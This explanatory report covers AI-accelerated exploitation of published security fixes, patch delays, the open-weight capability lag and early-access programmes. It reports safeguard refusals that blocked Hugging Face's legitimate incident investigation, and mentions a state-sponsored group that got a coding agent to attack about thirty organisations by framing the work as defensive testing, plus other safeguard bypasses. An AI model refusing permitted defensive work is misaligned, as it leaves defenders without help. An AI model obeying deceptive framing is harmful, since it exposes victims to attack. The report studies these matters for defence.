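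For a long time, the gap between releasing a fix and installing it was tolerable because few people could turn a fix into an exploit, and those who could needed time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days (publicly disclosed flaws).

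Releasing more fixes can temporarily give attackers more targets. Mozilla has searched Firefox with models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February 2026. It has since released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. The number of flaws that attackers can see and users have not yet patched is roughly the number of fixes per day multiplied by the number of days each flaw stays exposed. With seven times as many fixes, that exposure has to shrink to a seventh to keep the number of exposed flaws the same. In a sample of fixes from early 2026, Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days between a fix appearing in Firefox's public code and its release. If the wait was also 19 days in 2025 and Mozilla has since cut it to seven, attackers would still see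 about 2.6 times as many open flaws as before. Each target disappears once users update, and many would be of little use to an attacker.

### Turning published fixes into exploits

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how quickly the company's models could turn a fix into an exploit, using 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs contained in web pages. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no advisory or internet access. It had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, then write an exploit that read a secret file the engine should have kept out of reach. Mythos Preview produced the crash for 14 of the 18 fixes and the exploit for eight. Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the test, produced two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

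The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. The test used 21 kernel flaws that let a user with few privileges take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the system and eight to gain full control, which no other model managed. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely, yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one. Administrators who use such ratings to decide which updates can wait may need to be more careful.

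These tests left out some of an attacker's work. The researchers told the models which changes were security fixes, and they tested Firefox's engine alone, without the sandbox that limits what a hijacked web page can do to the rest of the computer. Their claim that a lone operator can turn a month of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon" goes beyond their results, since the eight Windows exploits took up to 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek, and the models produced none for the other 13 of the 21 flaws.

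An October study by the research organisation Epoch AI came closer to a real attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page opened. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, but the model recognised the relevant ones and chose its own method of attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, before the fixes it had used reached users.

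| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel | Complete Firefox browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested by | Anthropic | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| Targets | 18 fixes | 21 fixes | 6 versions |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Time | First in under 1 hour, all in about 12 | All within 18 hours | 12 to 48 hours each |
| Cost per exploit | Not stated | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

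Epoch's $1,000 covers only the computing for each successful attack. The team spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. If the same hidden flaw worked on several versions, the six successes are less independent than they look, and the next attacker will need a new one. But the model received no help after its first instruction, so it seems to have found that flaw too.

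Epoch also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better prompt or a stronger model. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that what worked on Firefox works on every browser. Attackers would not have needed special access to try, because anyone can download GLM 5.3, and none of the providers Epoch used refused or blocked the work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

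### When a rumour is enough

An attacker may not even need the fix to find the flaw. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that his AI agents could locate an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier 2026) quotes his account and the programmer Simon Willison's comment that finding flaws this quickly seems incompatible with the way open source projects keep new flaws secret.

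This is one expert's experience with one flaw, and someone who knew the software less well might have failed. But a rumour narrows the search, so this case fits Cloudflare's experience that agents do much better with a narrow search than with a whole program.

Announcing a fix in advance is risky because attackers can prepare for it too. In May 2026 the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, announced a critical update before releasing it so that site owners could get ready. A security team also used the notice to prepare, and SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports that the team had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch appeared. The team used Anthropic's Claude Code, which got stuck once and needed a person's help. The article's writer, a member of the team, estimates that an expert without AI would have taken at least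 a couple of days. The warning may still have been worth giving, because it allowed site owners to have staff ready to install the fix within the hour instead of learning of it the next morning.

### How long installation takes

Installing fixes is much slower. The flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities should be the most urgent to fix, because attackers already use them. Yet organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, according to the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the share was 38% a year earlier and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Most of the flaws were not fully fixed, so the median presumably covers only those that were.

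The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so AI can't explain the decline. Verizon attributes it to the number of flaws. CyberScoop and others reported that the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that even at their best, organisations fixed only 30–40% of cases in the first week. It also quotes the Verizon report's lead author, Alex Pinto: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the security company Qualys supplied the repair records, more than a billion of them over four years of reports.

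Other figures roughly agree, though they are weaker. The Times Leader editorial says that many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, but names no source. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86–97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. This means that firms leave some serious flaws open for a very long time, but not that they take 90 days to fix most flaws. If a firm fixes nine flaws out of ten within a week and never fixes the tenth, its open flaws will also be mostly old.

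Firms install fixes late partly through neglect, but also because patching can be complicated and disruptive. In Help Net Security's *Patching and preventing issues* (2026), Kunal Modasiya of Qualys explains that one flaw may need several patches or a change of settings. Often the security team has the update ready, but installing it means stopping an application that earns the company money. Many firms have also had an update break something and keep a system down for longer than planned, so a cautious firm tries the patch on a few isolated machines first. Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* that this normally takes seven to ten days if no exploit is known. With AI-assisted discovery, these firms have more updates to test in the same amount of time.

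Some equipment rarely gets updated. Industrial controllers and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or software that only the manufacturer can change, and some must run without interruption. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Now Finds the Bugs Faster Than We Can Fix Them*, an opinion piece, cites a water utility's controller certified in 2011 and a hospital infusion pump whose maker has changed hands twice. The source code may no longer exist, and there may be no supplier to ask for a patch.

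### Which delay matters most?

A customer's machine is exposed from the day an exploit exists until the customer installs the fix. The table assumes that the company releases the fix on day 0 and that an exploit exists on day 3. Day 3 is slower than in the experiments, but it matches the average that the security company Rapid7 reports for serious flaws used in real attacks. The table uses 43 days for slow installation, which is the median Verizon reports, and 11 days for managed updates, because that is when Microsoft's Autopatch service forces the last restarts.

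| Case | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow exploit, slow installation | Day 30 | Day 43 | 13 |
| Fast exploit, slow installation | Day 3 | Day 43 | 40 |
| Instant exploit, slow installation | Day 0 | Day 43 | 43 |
| Fast exploit, managed updates | Day 3 | Day 11 | 8 |
| Fast exploit, automatic updates | Day 3 | Day 2 | 0 |

When attackers need three days instead of a month to exploit a flaw, the exposure triples. Eliminating those three days would add only three more days of exposure, so attackers have already gained most of what they can from speed alone. Faster installation could still remove up to 40 days of exposure. Much of the attackers' current speed comes from people rather than AI, since Rapid7 also finds that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents. Rapid7's data, reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week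 of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority of all known flaws.

Stronger models can still increase exposure by exploiting a larger share of the fixed flaws. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 21 Windows flaws. If each of the eight were exposed for 40 days, a machine that needed all 21 fixes would accumulate 320 days of exposure, counting each exploitable flaw separately. If a later model exploited 16, the total would be 640 days. With managed updates, the totals would be 64 days for the present model and 128 for the later one. A company that installs fixes in 11 days would therefore be less exposed to the stronger model than a slow company is to the present one.

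The answer is different for a browser that updates itself. A Firefox user who restarts the browser the day after each release has almost no installation delay. But if the fix appeared in the public code 19 days before the release and an exploit took three days to develop, that user was still exposed for 17 days. Shortening the wait before release to seven days would cut the exposure to five days, though neither this nor the browser's automatic updates would help the owner of the infusion pump.

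### Can updates reach users sooner?

Automatic updating helps most where one company controls every step from writing a fix to installing it. Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart. It moved to a faster release cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), and both Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly is fast enough, since their exploits took at most two days to develop. But Mozilla says a browser needs several days of testing before release, so removing the delay entirely would carry some risk of sending a faulty version to about 200 million people.

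Modasiya recommends that companies install some updates everywhere at once and try others on a few machines first, depending on how much risk each update removes and how much damage it could do. That seems sensible for laptops and ordinary web servers, where a bad update is a nuisance, but it is harder to recommend for a machine that controls a chemical process.

India's computer emergency agency expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws under active attack within 12 hours, exposed critical flaws within a day and other serious ones within five days. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners told Infosecurity Magazine that time zones and approval chains make such deadlines hard to meet in a large international firm, and that the deadlines may encourage rushed fixes. Judging by Verizon's data, few organisations could meet them today.

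Rushed fixes may already be a problem. The security company Terra found that the share of open source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*. Terra doesn't directly attribute the rise to AI. Part of it may come from more people checking fixes, since flaws on the known-exploited list attract the most attention and are four times as likely to have a fix reported as broken. "Broken" here usually means that the patch blocked the reported attack but left a way round it. Such a patch shows attackers where the flaw is and gives users who installed it promptly a false sense of safety. Still, nearly 98% of fixes had no such report, so the finding supports testing patches better but not delaying their installation.

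### Can developers hide what they fixed?

Mozilla keeps the details of security bugs private until most users have updated. It has also gone back to withholding its regression tests until the release. These tests check that a repaired flaw hasn't returned, so they can reveal how to trigger it. Hiding them probably slows some attackers down, but in Anthropic's experiment Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws without them. Vague descriptions of the fixes didn't stop GLM 5.3 either.

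Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would close the first part of the gap, but it would make review harder for open source projects, whose outside contributors normally check each other's changes in public. It would not shorten the second part, because the Windows test showed that a capable model can work from the finished program. Microsoft already holds most of its fixes for one release a month. Bundling gives administrators a predictable date, but it leaves users with a known flaw for longer and then gives attackers the whole month's fixes at once.

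Vasek and Castellucci, in *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches*, go further and describe situations where it is better not to report a flaw, or not to patch it. Their argument resembles Rescorla's, and frequent rediscovery weakens it in the same way.

According to Thomas in *Firefox*, Mozilla published a more selective plan on 29 October. To take over a computer through Firefox, an attacker typically needs one flaw to run code inside the page and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla intends to release fixes for these two layers at different times, so that attackers can learn only half of an attack from the fixes visible at any moment. It hasn't said when this will start. The plan alone would not have stopped Epoch's most recent attacks, which combined one published fix with one unpublished flaw. It depends on the second flaw being hard to find, and Mozilla hopes that its own searches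 with frontier models will have removed the easy ones.

### Protection that doesn't wait for a patch

The SC Media article recommends treating flaws that are "unpatched and mitigated" separately from those that are "unpatched and exposed". While the permanent fix is in testing, a company can switch off the affected feature, restrict who can reach it, or add a filter that blocks the known attack. Each of these can take minutes, while a full update takes weeks. The company should then check that the measure blocks the exploit and its variants, and that legitimate users can still work. A filter written for one version of an attack can miss others, as can a patch that is too narrow, so these measures are only temporary protection until the permanent fix is installed.

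Pinto favours network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the others. It works against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it is one of the few measures available for hospital and factory equipment that can't be changed. For the same equipment, the Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece proposes altering the layout of a finished program in memory so that an exploit written for the original layout fails. The PHP attacks offer some support for this, since a similar shuffling of memory may explain why many public exploits failed. But Mythos Preview got past the Windows kernel's standard protections eight times, so such hardening reduces successful attacks but doesn't stop them all.

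Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting answer is to have fewer flaws to patch, for instance by moving critical components to programming languages that prevent common memory mistakes. Google did this for new Android code, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from such mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. That took years, even with Google's budget and full control of the code. A water utility can't rewrite its controller's software, and it can't isolate the device unless it knows the device is there. Equifax missed a server that its staff had been told to patch, and hospitals and factories own many more machines that are easy to overlook because people often don't think of them as computers.

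## How long is the defenders' head start, and who gets it?

Slow repairs and late updates would matter less if defenders had a head start of many months over attackers. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, has described a slightly different interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer. This is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, and society can use it to prepare, since the capability will spread anyway. The defenders' head start is usually shorter than the buffer, because a defender who waits two months for access to the model loses those two months.

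In *Asymmetry by Design*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes "differential access", in which developers would give defenders better or earlier access to a model's cyber abilities than others. Staged access is one way to do this.

A defender's head start depends on when it gets access to a new model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in early April 2026 and opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If attackers got a comparable model in October, the early partners would have had six months and the later ones four. Other defenders would have had none, although they would benefit from the partners' fixes to shared software.

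### How far do open-weight models trail?

Nobody can see exactly when attackers get a capability, so researchers look at when a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download, is released. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published its first measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

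AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The two results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such networks. The short-task result is also limited, because only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level, where differences between the strongest models probably matter most.

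The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests and also matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The research firm Lyptus put the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder (*AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Barry has since measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

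| Source | Open-weight models | Test | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Released January–September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Exploit writing and hacking puzzles | About 4 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Various | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |

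These estimates agree fairly well, but the tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. AISI's own figures are the best evidence that the gap has narrowed. Lyptus also estimated that the length of task closed models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of 5.7 months would mean open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long.

The lag also depends on the kind of work. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth to closed models on self-contained tasks but solved none of the firm's long attack scenarios. Defenders may therefore have less time before open-weight models can find flaws for attackers than before such models can carry out a whole intrusion alone.

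The release of an open-weight model is an imperfect sign that attackers have caught up, because some can already use closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against about thirty organisations in 2025. The group got the agent to comply by presenting the work as defensive testing. For a group like that, the head start ends when a closed model goes on sale. Rapid7's data suggest that other attackers are slow to adopt even free tools, which gives defenders longer than the lag implies.

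### Have open-weight models matched the jump of April 2026?

AISI warned that its result was not a forecast of when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose gains in cyber ability were among the largest it had seen. If open-weight models had followed with the usual lag, they would have matched them between August and November. In June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

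Open-weight models had not caught up by July. That month the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

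Z.ai says GLM-5.3, released in August, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at writing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. If Barry counted his six to seven months back from that release, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the closed models of January or February, before the April jump.

Two tests from November make the gap look smaller. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals had models attack simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. In the other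 test, the security firm A Security planted flaws in small web applications and ran its attack software with different models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model in the test. But this test included no Anthropic models, and small applications with planted flaws are much easier targets than Chrome.

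Open-weight models therefore seem close to closed ones at finding ordinary flaws, but still behind on long attacks and difficult exploits. They are also cheaper to use, an advantage that is missed when the lag is measured only by skill. In the Vals test, an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2–3 and one with OpenAI's model $17–46, so an attacker could make about six to 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

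The best closed models have meanwhile improved again. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. The test had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the network's router made the start easier than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models and plans to test other companies' models, so the lag on this kind of attack is unknown. AISI sees no evidence that progress will slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

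### Delays by open-weight developers

The lag depends partly on the companies that release open-weight models. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its security controls and gave selected security partners access to the model. Two weeks would add 7–12% to a lag of 120 to 210 days. That is enough time to repair a few urgent flaws but not to work through a long list.

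Z.ai kept its promise to release the weights, but the new licence requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Criminals will ignore this condition. Z.ai has restricted GLM-5.4 further, announcing it in November without a date for releasing the weights. Subscribers can use the model on Z.ai's own service, where the company can watch for misuse. Xataka notes that withholding the weights also gives people a reason to pay, so Z.ai may be delaying their release for commercial as well as security reasons.

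### How much can defenders finish in time?

Four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. The table compares this with the time needed to deal with one flaw after somebody finds it. The quick case uses two weeks for the fix, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that already had patches, and 11 days for installation with managed updates. It also assumes three days for checking. The slow case uses the 71 days that the PHP repair took, including checks, and Verizon's median of 43 days for installation.

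| | Quick case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the report | 3 days | Included in the fix |
| Write and release the fix | 14 days | 71 days |
| Install the fix | 11 days | 43 days |
| Total | 28 days | 114 days |
| Time left with a 120-day lag | 92 days | 6 days |
| Time left with a 210-day lag | 182 days | 96 days |

Even the slow case, at 114 days, fits within the lag, though by only six days if the lag is 120 days. It allows 43 days to install a fix, and many organisations take longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Installing each fix in one day would shorten the slow case to 72 days.

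At the recent pace of fixes, maintainers would not clear a backlog of thousands of flaws within the head start. Between late May and 2 November, the number of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 532, or about 3.2 a day across all the projects Anthropic reports flaws to. That left 4,458 reported flaws with no known fix. At the same pace, maintainers would fix about 390 of them in 120 days and 680 in 210 days, and would need nearly four years to fix them all. To fix them all and leave 43 days for installation, they would have to work about 18 times as fast if the head start is 120 days, or about eight times as fast if it is 210.

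But maintainers don't have to fix everything. If a tenth of the listed flaws are urgent and maintainers fix those first, the work would take about 137 days at the present pace, or 180 with installation. A head start of seven months would be long enough for that, but four months would not. Maintainers may also be able to fix more than 3.2 flaws a day, since many of the reports were new, though stronger models will keep adding to the list.

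Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, doubts that the AI laboratories are treating the head start as urgent. He points out that OpenAI spent about $6 million in tokens on a famous problem in fluid dynamics, roughly five times the cost of its Linux run. But five more Linux runs would add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be checked and repaired, unless OpenAI also paid for that work.

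### Who gets early access?

Project Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. Organisations from more than 15 countries joined in June, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to organisations that many people depend on is a sensible way to ration access, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, since a careless partner could give attackers access to the model's abilities.

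CNA reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing programme for vetted security teams and created three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's Daybreak has a defensive tier called Blue and a less restricted one called Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, the model it used to search Linux in October.

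| Tier | Who it is for | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open source maintainers, and researchers who have reported flaws before | Defensive work such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems | The fewest restrictions |
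| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Defenders, including individuals | Defensive work with frontier models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Offensive security researchers | Finding flaws and building exploits, with GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers |

Anthropic vets members of the Specialized tier together with the US government, and existing Glasswing partners move into it. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even 10,000 members would be at most 5% of that number.

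### Vetting and refusals

Admitting more people quickly means checking each of them less. Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics startup, looks for software flaws as a hobby. He told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had found a flaw years earlier and asked it to find others at least as bad. Two hours later he had a way to take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code, and Debian fixed it.

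A licence photo gives OpenAI a name to connect with suspicious activity and an account to close. It doesn't show what someone intends to do, and a criminal could use a stolen one. Stricter vetting would keep out more criminals, but also some people like Justicz. Anthropic requires researchers to have reported flaws before, which probably would not have excluded him but would exclude a talented newcomer.

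Justicz also complained that OpenAI had recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. That is only one person's account, but a more serious case in July raised the same problem. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, was investigating a break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out during a security test. The safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have removed that option.

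Attackers face much weaker restrictions when they use GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, it refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to help build an exploit when the request didn't state one. A company under attack has no time to apply for a higher access tier, so vetting helps most if organisations complete it before they need that access.

### Who is left out?

Small organisations seldom maintain software that would qualify them for a programme like Glasswing. This matters most for a hospital or small manufacturer with its own old programs, because no supplier will scan them and the organisation may not be able to afford to do it itself. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, but they must belong to an organisation to join the Red Team tier.

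Access also depends on nationality. Anthropic bars Chinese firms from Glasswing, according to a post that Mediafax reproduces. For a time the US government also shut out its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that on 12 June 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced that Glasswing was expanding abroad, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners working legally in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

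On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July international access to Fable resumed with tighter safeguards. The interruption to Fable lasted 19 days, or 9–16% of a head start of 120 to 210 days. The government reportedly acted because someone had bypassed the safeguards and could use the model to find unknown flaws and write exploits. That was a real danger, but the order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries from the models without notice. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

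Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries cannot afford to train frontier models. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models in reserve. A country could keep using an open-weight model on its own computers after an export order. But defenders would get the model on the same day as attackers, so it would give them no head start. These countries also cannot count on getting the next open-weight model, since China could restrict its companies' models as the United States did. Woodward and Rogoyski see all this as a growing danger more than an immediate one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failures that a country can fix without a frontier model.

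## What has happened to attacks since defenders got early access?

The companies that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 have now had it long enough for its effects to appear in public records. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used those records to study whether the companies found more flaws, how quickly they fixed them, and whether attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures. His study, dated November 2026, covers all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026. Its evidence of attacks comes from CISA's list of exploited flaws and a larger list from a security company.

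### Companies with and without access

The study follows 13 organisations, which Mosk calls the Glasswing firms. They are the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing (including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic) plus IBM, which joined in May. He mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from all its models. Russian companies are barred too, but they publish so few flaws in the catalogue that adding them barely changes the results.

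A further comparison uses 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. It stops at the end of May because some of them may have gained access when Anthropic widened the programme in June. Oracle averaged about 28 disclosed flaws a month before the launch and 719 a month from June to September.

Mosk compares how fast disclosures grew in each group. If disclosures triple in the group with early access and rise by half in the other, he attributes a doubling to early access. This removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' disclosures by the same proportion, but it assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. That is questionable because Anthropic chose its partners from the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world. However, disclosures in the two groups grew at similar rates in the months before access,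 and Mosk found no effect when he repeated the comparison as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. These rules date from 2021, and Mosk found no sign that they tightened in 2026. He cannot rule out that the authorities held back flaws that never reached a public database. His paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

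### More disclosures, at the same speed of repair

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of the previous 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those with above-average potential for damage, rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. The model found both memory mistakes, which an automatic test can easily confirm, and flaws such as missing permission checks, which require an understanding of what the program is meant to do. Disclosures of the two kinds rose by about the same proportion.

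Compared with the 26 other large firms, the rise was only about 40%, and the estimate is less certain. The figure is lower partly because this comparison ends after two months, when the effect was still building, and partly because most of these firms could use good public models. These included Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and which was also unavailable to Chinese firms. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the rise he attributed to Mythos Preview shrank from about 120% to about 63%. Part of the Glasswing firms' lead over Chinese companies may therefore come from Opus 4.6, which was already on general sale.

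The extra disclosures seem to be new discoveries. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. If a company had been clearing out old reports, the flaws it published would have waited longer. Flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32, accounting for about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been credited with any flaws in 2024.

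Mosk followed 7,237 established outside researchers, none of whom had access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. They were as active as before, so they had apparently moved to code where they faced less competition from AI. That could protect companies without early access, but the numbers per person are small. Researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms reported about one fewer flaw per person every two years, and part of that drop may continue a decline that began in 2025.

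Repairs did not slow down measurably. Mosk studied 658 flaws that outside researchers had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes findings to software makers and records the date. Relative to other companies, the Glasswing firms fixed these about as fast as before or faster, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. They had been slow before, though, fixing only 28% of such reports within 90 days. Linux distributions also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

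These figures include only flaws that companies have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A backlog of undisclosed flaws could therefore have been growing. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes.

### A smaller share of a larger number

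Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Early access may have made these companies' products safer, but the fall alone does not prove it.

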